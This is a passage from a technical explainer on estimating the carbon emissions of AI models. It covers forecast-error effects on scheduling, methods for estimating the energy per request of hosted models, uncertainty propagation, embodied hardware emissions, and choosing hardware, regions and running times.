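The clearest example is a three-hour job on the Texas grid. A forecast with an average error of 32% but a concordance of 95% gave the best possible time, while forecasts with errors of only 1–5% but lower concordance led to emissions up to 20% above the minimum. LiteCast's forecasts for Denmark also had a large error, 49%, largely because it overestimated wind power, yet in a sample week its schedules had emissions at most about 20% above the minimum. An error that lowers the forecast for every hour by a similar proportion doesn't change which hour is forecast to be cleanest.

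If a job uses constant power and can stop and restart freely, the order of hours is all that matters, because the scheduler simply takes the cleanest ones. It isn't enough for a job that must run without a break. Suppose a two-hour job has four hours to choose from (all figures invented, in g/kWh):

| | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 | Hour 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 100 | 210 | 190 | 200 |
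| Actual | 100 | 400 | 190 | 200 |

The forecast puts every hour in the right order, but the scheduler picks hours 1 and 2, which actually average 250 g/kWh. Hours 3 and 4 would have averaged 195 g/kWh, so the job emits 28% more than necessary.

If every hourly forecast is within 5% of the actual carbon intensity, a constant-power job scheduled from those forecasts will emit at most 1.05 ÷ 0.95 times the minimum, or about 10.5% extra. The 20% loss in Texas was possible because forecasts with an average error of 5% can have much larger errors in the few hours that determine the schedule.

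Across all 50 grids and many job lengths, emissions were 36% above the minimum with CarbonCast and about 22% above it with LiteCast. Refitting LiteCast as new data arrived, and moving jobs that hadn't started, reduced that excess to 17%. The 97% in the paper's abstract is a best case for jobs shorter than a day.

This comparison doesn't prove that order matters more than accuracy, because LiteCast had both a better order and smaller errors in all four grids for which the paper gives details. CarbonCast was also at a disadvantage because it was trained on 2022 data and had to forecast seven days ahead, although it was designed for four. The Texas example separates the two effects, but it covers only one day.

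### How signal errors affect decisions

In December 2025, Pourahmadi and colleagues wrote that nobody had systematically quantified how errors in carbon signals affect coordination between data centres and the grid. They expected moderate errors to do little harm as long as the order of the signal values stayed the same.

Li and colleagues had earlier tested individual schedulers in two simulations of a 20-megawatt cluster. They found that accounting for forecast uncertainty avoided a 5% increase in emissions when moving work in time and a 14% increase when moving it between regions. The savings were only 2.1 and 10.4 tonnes, and they describe the simulations as proofs of concept.

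Ferreira and colleagues also tested what happens when a scheduler switches from one provider to the other. They simulated an image-recognition service on 15 small servers in the five cities above. Switching providers changed which city looked cleanest in 14.6% of decisions, and which city received the most work in 43.5%.

That second number, which appears in the abstract, is easy to misread because the simulator's results vary between runs, even with the same data. At least one job moved in 77.1% of cases when the researchers changed provider, but also in 78.1% when they repeated a run with the same provider. The switch therefore had no visible effect on placement as a whole. The paper gives no such baseline for the 43.5%.

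Reported emissions rose by 15% with Wattnet's data, but each run used its own provider's figures. Wattnet's averages for the five cities are about 10% higher, so much of the increase is probably a difference in accounting. Many of the changes would also have had little effect on emissions, because the two cleanest cities were typically only about 5 g/kWh apart.

The result fits what Pourahmadi and colleagues expected. But the grid never changes in this simulation, so it doesn't test the coordination they proposed, in which the grid operator recalculates the signal after data centres respond to it.

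## How large the total error is: a worked estimate for a hosted model

A company that builds its service on a commercial model usually has bigger unknowns than tomorrow's carbon intensity. The provider keeps the model's size, chips and batch sizes secret, and may not disclose which data centre handles a request. The planner therefore can't use the SIMPLE law, which requires the model's dimensions, or WattGPU, which requires the specifications of both model and chip. The planner has to estimate energy use from the performance of similar models, the speed of the service's responses, or whatever the provider has published.

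### Estimating energy from throughput

A server's throughput is the number of tokens it generates per second for all its users together. Dividing the server's power by its throughput gives the energy per token. Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, in *Energy Use of AI Inference*, a 2025 preprint from Microsoft, built an estimate on this idea. The final version, *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, appeared in the journal *Joule* in 2026. The formula is

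**energy per request (Wh) = PUE × server power (kW) × output tokens ÷ (3.6 × tokens per second)**

where 3.6 converts kilojoules to watt-hours. Batching needs no term of its own, because a larger batch raises the throughput.

This estimate is for a 300-token answer from Llama 3.1 405B, an open model with 405 billion parameters, on a server with eight H100s. The server draws at most 10.2 kilowatts and typically about 70% of that, or 7.14 kilowatts. In one published benchmark, throughput was 3,662 tokens per second, which gives 0.20 watt-hours for the answer at a PUE of 1.2. In another benchmark of the same model, also on eight H100s and with requests of the same length, throughput was 2,050 tokens per second, which gives 0.35 watt-hours. Both benchmarks are in the data that Oviedo and colleagues used, so even for an open model the estimate depends heavily on which benchmark the planner picks.

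For a model whose details are secret, researchers estimate energy use with Monte Carlo sampling. They draw the inputs to the energy calculation at random from plausible values, compute the result, and repeat this 10,000 times.

| Input | Values |
|---|---|
| Server power | 40–90% of the maximum, centred on 70% |
| PUE | 1.05–1.40 |
| Input length | 500 tokens |
| Output length | Median of 300 tokens, with the middle half between 129 and 618 |
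| Throughput | Benchmarks of three open models with 253, 405 and 671 billion parameters |

The ranges for power and PUE contain 90% of the draws. The median result is 0.31 watt-hours per request, and the middle half lies between 0.16 and 0.60. In the preprint, the median was 0.34 and the middle half was 0.18 to 0.67, so the revision changed little. For reasoning models, with a median of 5,000 output tokens, the final estimate is 3.91 watt-hours.

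Much of the range from 0.16 to 0.60 watt-hours comes from the difference between short and long answers rather than from uncertainty in the average energy of a request. The middle half of the output lengths spans a factor of almost five. In its own account of the study from June 2026, Microsoft gives 0.16 to 0.60 watt-hours as the energy of a typical query, although by construction half of the sampled queries fall outside that range.

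The method is easier to check on open models because other researchers have measured them. The next table uses measurements from ML.ENERGY, a public benchmark, adjusted where necessary to the 8-bit arithmetic that Oviedo and colleagues assume. The measurements cover only the GPUs, so the last column multiplies them by 1.72, the ratio of a prompt's total energy to its active AI chip energy that Elsworth and colleagues found at Google.

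| Model | Estimated median (Wh) | Measured, GPUs only (Wh) | Measured × 1.72 (Wh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.19 |

The estimates for the two Llama models agree well with the adjusted measurements, but the one for Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model, is about a third of the adjusted measurement. Oviedo and colleagues count Mixtral as a success because 0.11 is just inside the middle half of their estimates. That is a lenient test, since the range is wide mainly because request lengths vary.

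The throughput figures also come from fully loaded servers, which is reasonable for a popular chatbot but much less so for a model that few people use. The estimate is probably too low for very long answers, because it keeps throughput constant beyond the 4,000 output tokens that the benchmarks cover, while real servers slow down as the KV cache grows.

### Estimating energy from response times

Anyone can time a commercial model from outside. Jegham, Abdelatti and colleagues (2025), in *How Hungry is AI?*, used published timings to estimate the energy use of 30 models:

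**energy = (output tokens ÷ speed + delay before the first token) × share of server power × PUE**

Speed here means the tokens per second that one user receives. The researchers estimate each request's share of the power by assuming that a large model occupies an eight-GPU server, that the server draws roughly half its maximum of 10.2 kilowatts, and that eight requests share it. Each request then accounts for about 0.65 kilowatts, so a two-second answer uses about 0.4 watt-hours at a PUE of 1.12. Their estimate for a short request to OpenAI's GPT-4o (100 tokens in, 300 out) is 0.42 watt-hours, plus or minus 0.13.

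The plus or minus 0.13 mostly reflects variation in response times, and the batch size is a larger source of error. Jegham and colleagues consider batches of 4 to 16 plausible because most models start answering within a second. In their sensitivity test, doubling the batch from 4 to 8 cuts energy by about 45%, and doubling it again to 16 cuts the remaining energy by 43%. The estimate for GPT-4o would therefore be about 0.76 watt-hours with a batch of 4 and 0.24 with a batch of 16.

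Eight users who each receive 300 tokens in two seconds get 1,200 tokens per second in total, well below both benchmarks for Llama 3.1 405B. Jegham and colleagues also assume less power per server than Oviedo and colleagues do, which offsets part of the difference, so 0.42 and 0.31 are close partly by chance.

Response time is also an ambiguous sign of energy use. An answer can be slow because the server is inefficient, or because the provider has put many users in one batch, which lowers the energy per request. The method estimates higher energy use in both cases. For a short request, it estimates 1.10 watt-hours for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.25 watt-hours for Llama 3.3 70B. The two models have the same size and design, and the method assumes the same hardware for both, so the difference must come from the timings.

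The response-time method estimates 1.99 watt-hours for Llama 3.1 405B. Caravaca and colleagues measured 0.35 watt-hours for the GPUs alone at the same output length. Multiplying that by 1.72 gives 0.60 watt-hours, so the estimate is more than three times too high.

### Estimating energy from a guessed model size

EcoLogits starts from the model's size instead. *EcoLogits* (Rincé and Banse, 2025) describes the tool as a life-cycle assessment of a single request. It adds the electricity used by the server and data centre to a share of the impact of making and transporting the hardware, but leaves out disposal, training, networks and users' devices. OpenGateLLM uses EcoLogits, and its documentation, *environmental footprint*, lists the inputs as the total and active parameter counts, the number of output tokens, the response time and the electricity zone. If the active parameter count is missing,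 OpenGateLLM uses the total, so it would overestimate the energy use of a mixture-of-experts model.

For commercial models, Rincé and Banse have to make what they call "educated guesses" about the parameter count and hardware. RESET's *Ecologits Estimates Resource Consumption of Language Models* reports that the developers draw on leaks and estimates of what the models cost to develop. The developers added minimum and maximum values to the web calculator in 2025.

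These ranges can still be far from other estimates. Elsworth and colleagues quote 1.83 to 6.95 watt-hours from the calculator for a 50-token answer. The low end is nearly eight times Google's measured figure for a typical prompt, even though the answer to that prompt is probably longer. A larger model may explain some of the gap, but a planner should treat such a result as an upper estimate for a busy service.

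### What Google measured

Google's figure of 0.24 watt-hours per Gemini text prompt is the best check on these methods, because Google knows the hardware and can meter it. Google published the figure in August 2025, based on data from May 2025. It covers the whole server, idle machines, building overhead, and the smaller models that route prompts and rank answers. It leaves out training, data storage, networks outside the data centre and users' devices.

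The throughput method's estimate of 0.31 is 29% higher than Google's figure, and the estimate of 0.42 from response times is 75% higher. An error of a factor of ten is therefore unlikely for an ordinary chat request to a large provider. But the comparison doesn't show that either method is accurate to within 75%. Google did not publish the length of its prompts, the size of its models or its mix of chips, so an estimate could be close to Google's figure even if it used the wrong values for all three.

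Google's emissions figure needs more care than its energy figure because it gives Google credit for the clean power it buys. The published 0.03 grams of CO2e per prompt uses a market-based intensity of 94 g/kWh. With Google's location-based intensity of 345 g/kWh, the electricity for the same prompt causes 0.083 grams. Adding the 0.010 grams that Google attributes mainly to making the hardware brings the total to about 0.09 grams, three times the published figure.

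The measurement is also old. Google reports that the energy of its median prompt fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025, mostly because of changes to the models. A planner who used the exact May 2024 figure for May 2025 would have overestimated the energy by a factor of 33, a larger error than any discussed so far.

Newer disclosures don't establish how large the error is. Microsoft's 2026 figures are modelled from benchmarks of open models, not measured on Copilot, its own assistant. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, complained in February that the major labs still refused to quantify their energy use fully, and considered a July 2025 report from the French company Mistral the best data available. Mistral estimated the life-cycle emissions of a 400-token answer at 1.14 grams of CO2e. Mytton, in *Energy use of AI inference*, points out that the figures from OpenAI,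 Google and Mistral are hard to compare because they cover different equipment and workloads and use different units.

### Why a median can't be multiplied by the number of requests

As with GitHub Copilot's token counts, a few very demanding prompts can raise the average far above the median. Google's published "median" is itself an average for one model. Elsworth and colleagues calculate the average energy per prompt for each model, rank the models by this average, and count through the prompts in that order until they reach the halfway point. They then report the average for the model that serves the prompt at that point.

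The next table applies this to an invented service with three models.

| Model | Share of prompts | Average energy per prompt (Wh) | Energy for a million prompts (kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60% | 0.2 | 120 |
| Medium | 30% | 0.5 | 150 |
| Reasoning | 10% | 4.0 | 400 |
| **All prompts** | 100% | 0.67 | 670 |

The median prompt uses 0.2 watt-hours because the small model serves it. Multiplying that by a million prompts gives 200 kilowatt-hours, less than a third of what the service uses. The reasoning model's energy use could double without changing the median.

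Oviedo and colleagues provide a more realistic case. Multiplying their median of 0.31 watt-hours per request by a billion requests gives 0.31 gigawatt-hours, but they estimate that serving those requests takes 0.73 gigawatt-hours. Long answers raise the average to roughly 0.56 watt-hours per request. They then multiply by 1.31, which allows 8% for daily swings in demand, 10% for networking and 10% for spare servers. If a tenth of the requests go to reasoning models with long outputs, the total rises to 1.7 gigawatt-hours.

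The 8% is based on an assumed average server load of 75%. In this calculation, a server draws 2.7 kilowatts when idle and 11.3 at full load, so the same formula would add 96% at an average load of 20%. This may partly explain why Google found that little-used models take a disproportionate amount of energy. A planner who chooses an unpopular model should expect it to use more energy per request than the published median.

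### Combining the errors

Wang, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Hugging Carbon*, faced a similar problem with missing information. They estimated the emissions from training 5,227 open models, most of which came with few details about the hardware or location. Their calculation multiplies several uncertain inputs, and for such a product the usual first-order rule is

**relative error of the result = √(sum of the squared relative errors of the inputs)**

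Suppose a planner knows the energy per request to within 20%, PUE to within 5% and carbon intensity to within 10%. The combined error is √(0.04 + 0.0025 + 0.01), or about 23%. This is less than the 35% sum of the three because independent errors are unlikely to all be in the same direction. Squaring also makes the largest error dominate, so energy per request accounts for 76% of the variance, carbon intensity for 19% and PUE for 5%.

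These percentages depend entirely on the errors the planner assumes. Wang and colleagues ran a Monte Carlo test with assumed errors of 30% in the amount of computation, 20% in hardware efficiency and 10% in carbon intensity. The test attributed 66%, 27% and 7% of the variance to the three inputs. Squaring each assumed error and dividing by the sum of the squares gives 64%, 29% and 7%, so the test adds almost no evidence about which input is actually the least certain.

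The rule can also make an estimate look too accurate. For models whose training computation is known but whose hardware is not, the rule combines the largest input errors that Wang and colleagues list into a total error of 42%. When they hid the hardware details of well-documented models and estimated the emissions again, the median error was 57%. For models with only a known parameter count, the rule gives a total error of at most 89%, but the median error in the test was 99%. Either the inputs were less certain than listed, or their errors were correlated.

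Linked errors are likely for a hosted model too. Someone who underestimates a model's size will probably also underestimate the number of chips it needs. Both errors lower the estimate, so the rule for independent errors does not apply.

It makes more sense to state large errors as a factor than as a percentage. Wang and colleagues put the error for their least documented models at 90–150%. An error of plus or minus 120% would put a 10-tonne estimate between −2 and 22 tonnes, but training a model can't remove CO2 from the air. "Within a factor of 3" means between a third of the estimate and three times it, so the range stays above zero.

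Factors multiply, and their logarithms add up, so the same rule works on a logarithmic scale:

**ln(overall factor) = √(sum of the squared ln(factor) of each input)**

Monte Carlo sampling is more flexible because it also works when inputs are linked or skewed, or when the calculation includes an addition, such as the share of embodied emissions. The planner draws a value for each input, calculates the total and repeats this thousands of times. If 10,000 results are sorted from lowest to highest, the 500th and the 9,500th mark the ends of a 90% range.

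### From watt-hours to grams

Suppose a company expects to send a million ordinary chat requests a day to a large commercial model. The estimate should start from the average energy per request. Oviedo and colleagues give 0.73 gigawatt-hours per billion requests, or 0.73 watt-hours each, including building overhead. Dividing by 1.21, the middle of their PUE range, leaves 0.60 watt-hours for the servers.

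Estimating the error in that number takes judgement, but the earlier comparisons give some guidance. Changing the batch size from 8 to either 4 or 16 changes the result by a factor of about 1.8. The throughput method's medians for open models range from 0.09 watt-hours for Llama 3.1 70B to 0.63 for DeepSeek-R1, the largest model in the sample, which is a factor of about 2.6 either side of the middle. This range excludes Mixtral, whose 0.06 watt-hours looked too low against the measurement. Combining 1.8 and 2.6 with the logarithmic rule gives a total error of a factor of about 3.

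Each range in the next table should contain the true value nine times out of ten. The 10% error in carbon intensity is typical of forecasts for a known grid. If the region is unknown, the range runs from Sweden's average of 23 g/kWh to Poland's 704, and the central value is their geometric mean.

| Input | Low | Central | High | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server energy per average request (Wh) | 0.20 | 0.60 | 1.80 | 3.0 |
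| PUE | 1.05 | 1.21 | 1.40 | 1.15 |
| Carbon intensity, region known (g/kWh) | 318 | 350 | 385 | 1.1 |
| Carbon intensity, region unknown (g/kWh) | 23 | 127 | 704 | 5.5 |

With the region known, the central estimate takes two steps. Multiplying 0.60 watt-hours by 1.21 gives 0.726, or 0.000726 kilowatt-hours. At 350 g/kWh, that is 0.25 grams of CO2e per request. The logarithmic rule gives these results for both cases:

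| | Region known | Region unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Central estimate (g) | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 90% range (g) | 0.08–0.77 | 0.01–0.71 |
| Overall factor | 3.0 | 7.7 |
| Share of variance from energy | 98% | 29% |
| Share of variance from PUE | under 2% | under 1% |
| Share of variance from carbon intensity | under 1% | 70% |

When the planner knows the region, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the energy per request. A perfect forecast of carbon intensity would leave the overall error at a factor of 3.0. It would be more useful to ask the provider about batching or model size, or to find a measured figure for a similar service.

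When the region is unknown, carbon intensity is the largest source of error. Learning the region reduces the total error from a factor of 7.7 to 3.0, whereas learning the exact energy per request would reduce it only to 5.6. The best first step is therefore to ask where the provider will run the requests, and a provider may be more willing to answer that than to reveal the size of its model.

Wang and colleagues use a world average of 445 g/kWh for models whose training region they can't identify. Using that average here would give 0.32 grams, more than three times the central estimate. Both estimates are defensible because the distribution is skewed. If the inputs follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the average of all the draws is about 0.20 grams, more than twice the median. A planner who has a list of the provider's data centres should draw from that list, weighting each one by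 how likely it is to receive the work, instead of using the whole range from Sweden to Poland.

The low end of the unknown-region range is also unrealistically low, because the calculation so far covers only electricity. It leaves out the hardware's embodied emissions, which a cleaner grid can't lower. Scaling Google's figure of 0.010 grams for hardware by energy use adds about 0.03 grams per request. That is roughly an eighth of the electricity emissions in the first case, but more than the 0.017 grams that the electricity would cause on the Swedish grid.

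### Which errors average out

Single requests vary far more than the average does. If their energy follows the pattern that Oviedo and colleagues found, the standard deviation is about 1.3 times the average. For independent requests, the random error in the average falls with the square root of their number:

| Number of requests | Random error in their average energy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 130% |
| 100 | 13% |
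| 10,000 | 1.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.13% |

Over the first day's million requests, the random differences between short and long answers almost average out. The factor of 3 doesn't shrink, because it describes errors that every request shares, such as a wrong guess about the model's size or the average answer length.

Over a year, the service in the known region would emit about 93 tonnes from electricity, with a 90% range of 30 to 280 tonnes. This estimate is as uncertain in percentage terms as the one for an average request.

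A Monte Carlo simulation can hide this if the planner sets it up wrongly. Oviedo and colleagues draw a new PUE, server power and output length for each sample, which is fine for showing how much individual requests might differ. But adding up a million such samples would treat each request as if it went to a different data centre, so the errors would cancel and the daily total would appear accurate to a fraction of a percent. The planner should instead draw the model size, batch size, PUE and region once per run, and draw only the request length separately for each request.

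Wang and colleagues estimate an error of about 40% in the total emissions of all 5,227 models. They weight the errors of their well-documented, partly documented and poorly documented models by each group's share of emissions and add them up. This assumes that the errors of individual models don't cancel, which is the safer choice because the same guesses about hardware and efficiency are used in thousands of the estimates. If the errors were independent, they would largely cancel and the total would be much more certain.

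## Choosing hardware, location and running time

A forecast that is wrong by a factor of 3 can still show which of two plans emits less, because the same error often affects both. But a comparison of hardware must also include the emissions from manufacturing it, which matter most where the electricity is clean.

### Estimating embodied emissions

The usual method for estimating emissions from making a chip starts with the chip's area. *Unveiling Environmental Impacts of Large Language Model Serving* (Wu, Hua and Ding, 2025) attributes emissions per square centimetre to the factory's electricity, the gases and chemicals it uses, and the raw materials. The planner divides by the yield, the share of chips that work, to account for waste. At a yield of 0.875, the factory discards one chip in eight, so the estimate for each working chip rises by 14%. The planner then adds an amount for each gigabyte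 of memory.

Nguyen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Sustainable Large Language Model Serving*, applied this method to two Nvidia GPUs. It gave 10.3 kilograms of CO2e for the T4, released in 2018, and 26.6 for the RTX 6000 Ada, released in 2023. They spread these totals over an assumed life of five years:

**embodied share = embodied emissions × running time ÷ lifetime**

For the RTX 6000 Ada, this comes to 0.6 grams an hour.

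Other estimates are much higher. *EcoServe* (Li, Hu et al., 2025) also counts the circuit board, the cooling parts and the power supply. It estimates that cooling and power parts add about 11 kilograms per 100 watts of rated power, or 78 kilograms for a 700-watt chip. In one calculation, it assumes 120 kilograms for a GPU and another 800 for the rest of the server.

The next table shows the embodied share of the RTX 6000 Ada's total emissions on three grids. The first percentage column gives the highest shares that Nguyen and colleagues report. The other two columns assume that the GPU always draws its rated 300 watts.

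| Grid | Carbon intensity (g/kWh) | Highest reported share | Share at 300 W, 26.6 kg embodied | Share at 300 W, 120 kg embodied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Québec | 31 | 30.7% | 6.1% | 23% |
| California | 262 | 5.0% | 0.8% | 3.4% |
| PacifiCorp East (western US) | 647 | 2.1% | 0.3% | 1.4% |

The reported shares imply that the GPU was drawing only about 44 watts, which is a light load. Embodied emissions are small on the two dirtier grids under any of these assumptions. In Québec they range from minor to almost a third of the total, so the planner can't ignore them.

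The formula also leaves out idle time. If a GPU runs requests for only a third of its life, the formula assigns them only a third of its embodied emissions. To account for all of those emissions, the planner should divide them by the hours the GPU is expected to spend running requests, which triples the share per request in this example.

### Spreading training emissions over requests

Training creates the same problem, because the share per request depends on a forecast of lifetime use. Take the model mentioned earlier whose training emitted 50.5 tonnes and which emits at least 0.368 grams per answer:

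| Answers over the model's life | Training share per answer |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 5.05 g |
| 137 million | 0.37 g |
| 1 billion | 0.05 g |

If a developer overestimates a model's lifetime use by a factor of three, the training emissions assigned to each answer will be a third of what they should be. Suppose the developer expects a billion answers and assigns 0.05 grams to each, but a better model replaces this one after 200 million. Those answers account for only 10 of the 50 tonnes emitted in training, and the other 40 are not counted in anyone's footprint. This is less of a problem for a GPU because it can also run the replacement model.

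The developer can limit the problem by publishing the training total alongside the share per request, so that others can recalculate the share later. Giving the share for both a low and a high forecast of use also helps.

Training emissions affect a planner's decision when a company considers training its own smaller model. If training would emit 5 tonnes and the new model would save 0.1 grams per request (both figures are invented), the savings would offset the training emissions after 50 million requests. A company that expects 60 million requests has little margin for error, while one that expects a billion can safely go ahead.

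### EcoServe as a planning method

EcoServe chooses a mix of hardware for an expected workload. It divides the requests into slices by input and output length and treats prefill and decode separately. An optimisation program then decides:

- which type of GPU handles each slice
- how many GPUs of each type to provide
- how many processor cores and how much memory each slice gets

The program minimises a weighted sum of cost and emissions, though Li and colleagues normally give cost no weight. It must assign every slice a GPU type, with enough cores and memory and acceptable response times. There must also be enough GPUs of each type to carry the load. A slice's load is its request rate divided by the highest rate one GPU can handle within the time limits. If a slice receives 12 requests per second and one GPU can handle 5, the load is 2.4 and the slice needs three GPUs. A second slice with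 a load of 0.5 would fit on the same three.

The full method has four strategies. For the first three, the baseline is a single type of hardware chosen for speed. For recycling, it is a fixed schedule that replaces both GPUs and hosts every 4 years:

| Strategy | What changes | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Rightsize | Matches GPU types to slices | 15–30% |
| Reduce | Removes memory and storage that the service doesn't need | 12–29% |
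| Reuse | Runs offline work on the host's idle processors | up to 25% |
| Recycle | Replaces GPUs every 3 years and hosts every 9 | about 16% |

Li and colleagues report a combined saving of 47%. They describe it as an average in the evaluation but as a maximum in the abstract, so a planner should treat it as an optimistic estimate.

Planners can also expect to save less if they would not have bought the fastest chip for every job anyway. EcoServe saved an average of 26.5% on a simulated two-minute workload compared with Splitwise, an existing method that already mixes A100s and H100s.

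The recycling result assumes that GPU efficiency doubles every 3.5 years and that the host has much higher embodied emissions than the GPU. The 26.6-kilogram estimate for a GPU would make frequent GPU replacement look even better. A company that rents cloud servers can't choose when to replace the host or how much memory it has, so its main options are rightsizing and reuse.

EcoServe also needs measurements of each model on each type of GPU. A predictor such as WattGPU could narrow the list of chips first.

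### When older GPUs emit less

Nguyen and colleagues found that the old T4 sometimes used less energy than the RTX 6000 Ada. When processing one request at a time, it used 28% less for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and 20% less for one with 7 billion. But it used 1.4 times as much for the 3-billion-parameter model, and up to 2.9 times as much with larger batches. The T4 is also slower, and its 16 gigabytes of memory were too little for some tests.

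They conclude that older GPUs may be preferable on clean grids, where embodied emissions make up a larger share of the total. A company can check this by comparing the emissions from the extra electricity an old GPU uses with those from making a new one. If the company already owns the old GPU, its embodied emissions have already occurred. The next table shows how much extra power the old GPU can draw, on average over five years, before buying a new one would have emitted less.

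| Grid | New GPU at 26.6 kg | New GPU at 120 kg |
|---|---|---|
| Québec | 20 W | 88 W |
| California | 2.3 W | 10 W |
| PacifiCorp East | 0.9 W | 4.2 W |

If the old GPU needs 50 watts more for the same work, the new GPU is clearly better in California. In Québec, the extra electricity causes 68 kilograms of emissions over five years, so whether the new GPU is better depends on which estimate of its embodied emissions is right.

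*GreenLLM* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2024) combines old and new GPUs in two ways. In the first, an A100 handles prefill and an older T4 or V100 handles decode. The A100 must then send the KV cache to the older GPU, which for a 7-billion-parameter model took more than 10 gigabits per second even at one request per second. The second uses speculative decoding, in which a small model on the old GPU proposes several tokens and the large model on the A100 checks them together. This needs far less network capacity than the first.

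In tests on chat, code completion and summarisation, GreenLLM cut emissions by up to 40.6% compared with a single A100 running the 7-billion-parameter model in the standard way. The savings came mainly at low request rates. At higher rates, GreenLLM stopped using the old GPU and ran both models on the A100. Some of the benefit therefore comes from speculative decoding, which also works without old hardware.

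Shi and colleagues found smaller emissions savings on clean grids, which seems to contradict Nguyen and colleagues. The results differ because Shi and colleagues' system, GreenLLM, adds an old GPU to a new one instead of replacing the new one. The extra GPU raises embodied emissions, which the system has to offset by saving energy, and saving energy avoids fewer emissions where electricity is clean. At 17 g/kWh, GreenLLM still cut emissions by up to 27.9%.

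That figure is probably too high for a real service. In the tests, the old GPU was in a separate server, but the researchers measured only the GPUs' power. A second server's processors and memory also draw power, even when idle, which could easily cancel out the saving at the low request rates where GreenLLM works best.

### Emissions per acceptable answer

A comparison of emissions per token favours small models, even if many of their answers are useless. Wu and colleagues propose a method called FUEL that counts only the tokens that meet set standards:

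**emissions per acceptable token = total emissions ÷ tokens that meet the quality and speed limits**

The first token must arrive within one second and each later token within 200 milliseconds. A separate model scores the quality of each answer, and the user of the method chooses the minimum score.

Suppose a small model emits 100 grams of CO2e per million tokens and 40% of those tokens are acceptable, while a large model emits 180 grams and 90% are acceptable (invented figures). The small model then emits 250 grams per million acceptable tokens, and the large one emits 200.

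When Wu and colleagues ran Qwen2.5 models on an H100 with the strictest quality limit and one request per second, the 7-billion-parameter model emitted more than 1.8 times as much carbon per acceptable token as the 32-billion-parameter model. With a low quality limit, the smallest model emitted the least. Above four requests per second, the largest model was too slow to qualify.

FUEL's unit gives a long-winded answer more weight than a short one of the same quality, so a planner should count acceptable answers instead. It would also be better to judge quality on the service's own tasks, since the ranking depends heavily on the minimum score.

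The same study compared an L40 GPU with an H100. The L40 had lower emissions at low request rates, and the H100 had lower emissions at high ones. Wu and colleagues attribute the L40's advantage to its lower embodied emissions, but their numbers don't support this. The GPU and processor in the H100 server have embodied emissions of 73 kilograms, compared with 37 for those in the L40 server. Over five years, that difference equals the emissions from a constant power draw of less than 2 watts, at the 518 g/kWh they assume. The L40 probably did better at low request rates because it draws less power when lightly loaded.

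### Choosing a cloud region

Chen, Gao and Zou (2026), in *Green AI Carbon Optimizer*, estimate the emissions of a training run in more than 100 cloud regions before it starts, by multiplying its energy use by each region's PUE and carbon intensity. Eight A100s at 400 watts each use 320 kilowatt-hours in 100 hours. These are some of the results:

| Region | Carbon intensity (g/kWh) | PUE | Emissions (kg) |
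|---|---|---|---|
| Montréal (Google) | 22 | 1.10 | 7.7 |
| Stockholm (Amazon) | 40 | 1.10 | 14.1 |
| Oregon (Google) | 120 | 1.10 | 42.2 |
| Tokyo (Google) | 510 | 1.13 | 184.4 |
| Sydney (Google) | 680 | 1.15 | 250.2 |
| Sydney (Amazon) | 680 | 1.25 | 272.0 |

Moving from the worst region to the best cuts emissions by 97%, but few companies start in the worst region. Moving from Oregon to the best region cuts emissions by 82%.

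The tool ranks regions by a score that weights carbon intensity at 40%, the share of renewable power at 40% and PUE at 20%. A planner can instead rank them by estimated emissions. Renewable share adds nothing to that estimate, and including it in the score penalizes nuclear power, which also has low emissions. A planner who ranked regions by renewable share alone would choose Stockholm, where the run would emit 82% more than in Montréal.

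The choice of carbon signal matters more than the score. In *CATS*, Chen and Zong (2026) compared cloud locations using WattTime's marginal emission rates for 2022 to 2024. Sweden averaged 1,735 pounds per megawatt-hour, or 787 g/kWh, more than twice the rate in northern California. By that measure, Stockholm would be one of the worst places for a short training run. A planner who wants to reduce the grid's emissions, not just the reported figure, should check whether the locations rank the same under a different signal.

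For live serving, the calculation should use the service's expected power draw over a year, including idle time, in place of rated power and a fixed number of hours. The planner also has to remove regions that can't do the job:

- **Latency:** Light in optical fibre travels about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a signal takes at least 160 milliseconds to go from Sydney to Montréal and back. That is acceptable for a chat service that has one second to produce its first token. It is too slow for code completion, for which Shi and colleagues set a limit of 125 milliseconds.
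- **Data rules:** A law or contract may require personal data to stay in one country. If it has to stay in Australia, the choice in the table is between two Sydney regions, and the saving is 8%.
- **Capacity:** The region needs enough of the chosen GPUs for the busiest hour. Chen and colleagues collected data on GPU availability, but their score doesn't use it. If the service has to survive the loss of a region, the planner needs spare GPUs elsewhere and should include their idle power.

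### Running work at cleaner times

Chen and Zong built their simulator, CATS, to test how much an operator can save by moving work in time or between regions. They simulated one day in April 2024, with 600,000 tasks divided equally among grid regions in California, Texas, Iowa and the Washington DC area. Most tasks generated text, and the rest involved speech, images or video. Each region had 65 GPUs of four types, which were busy 37% of the time on average.

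The speed-first baseline runs each task on the local GPU that will finish it soonest. The carbon-first policy picks the local GPU with the lowest predicted emissions, and the other two policies also choose a time or region.

| Policy | Change in emissions | Change in energy | Average time per task, including waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-first | – | – | 9 s |
| Carbon-first | −14.7% | −14.9% | 54 s |
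| Moving in time | −16.1% | −14.9% | 67 s |
| Moving between regions | −38.4% | −1.0% | 136 s |

Nearly all of the policy's 16.1% saving comes from using more efficient GPUs, which carbon-first also does. Moving work to cleaner hours saves only another 1.7%. When every GPU was an A100, the policy saved about 2%. It postponed just 0.4% of tasks, partly because the researchers capped how much work it could postpone. It also made 3.3% of tasks miss their deadlines, almost all of them ordinary tasks waiting behind postponed ones.

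Moving work between regions saved much more, but a chat user won't wait two minutes for an answer. The simulation also used the day's actual marginal rates instead of forecasts, so a real scheduler would probably save less.

Operators can hardly shift when live chat runs. WattTime's signal changes every five minutes, and an answer that has to start within a second will nearly always run in the same interval as the request. Operators can choose from many hours for a batch job due the next morning.

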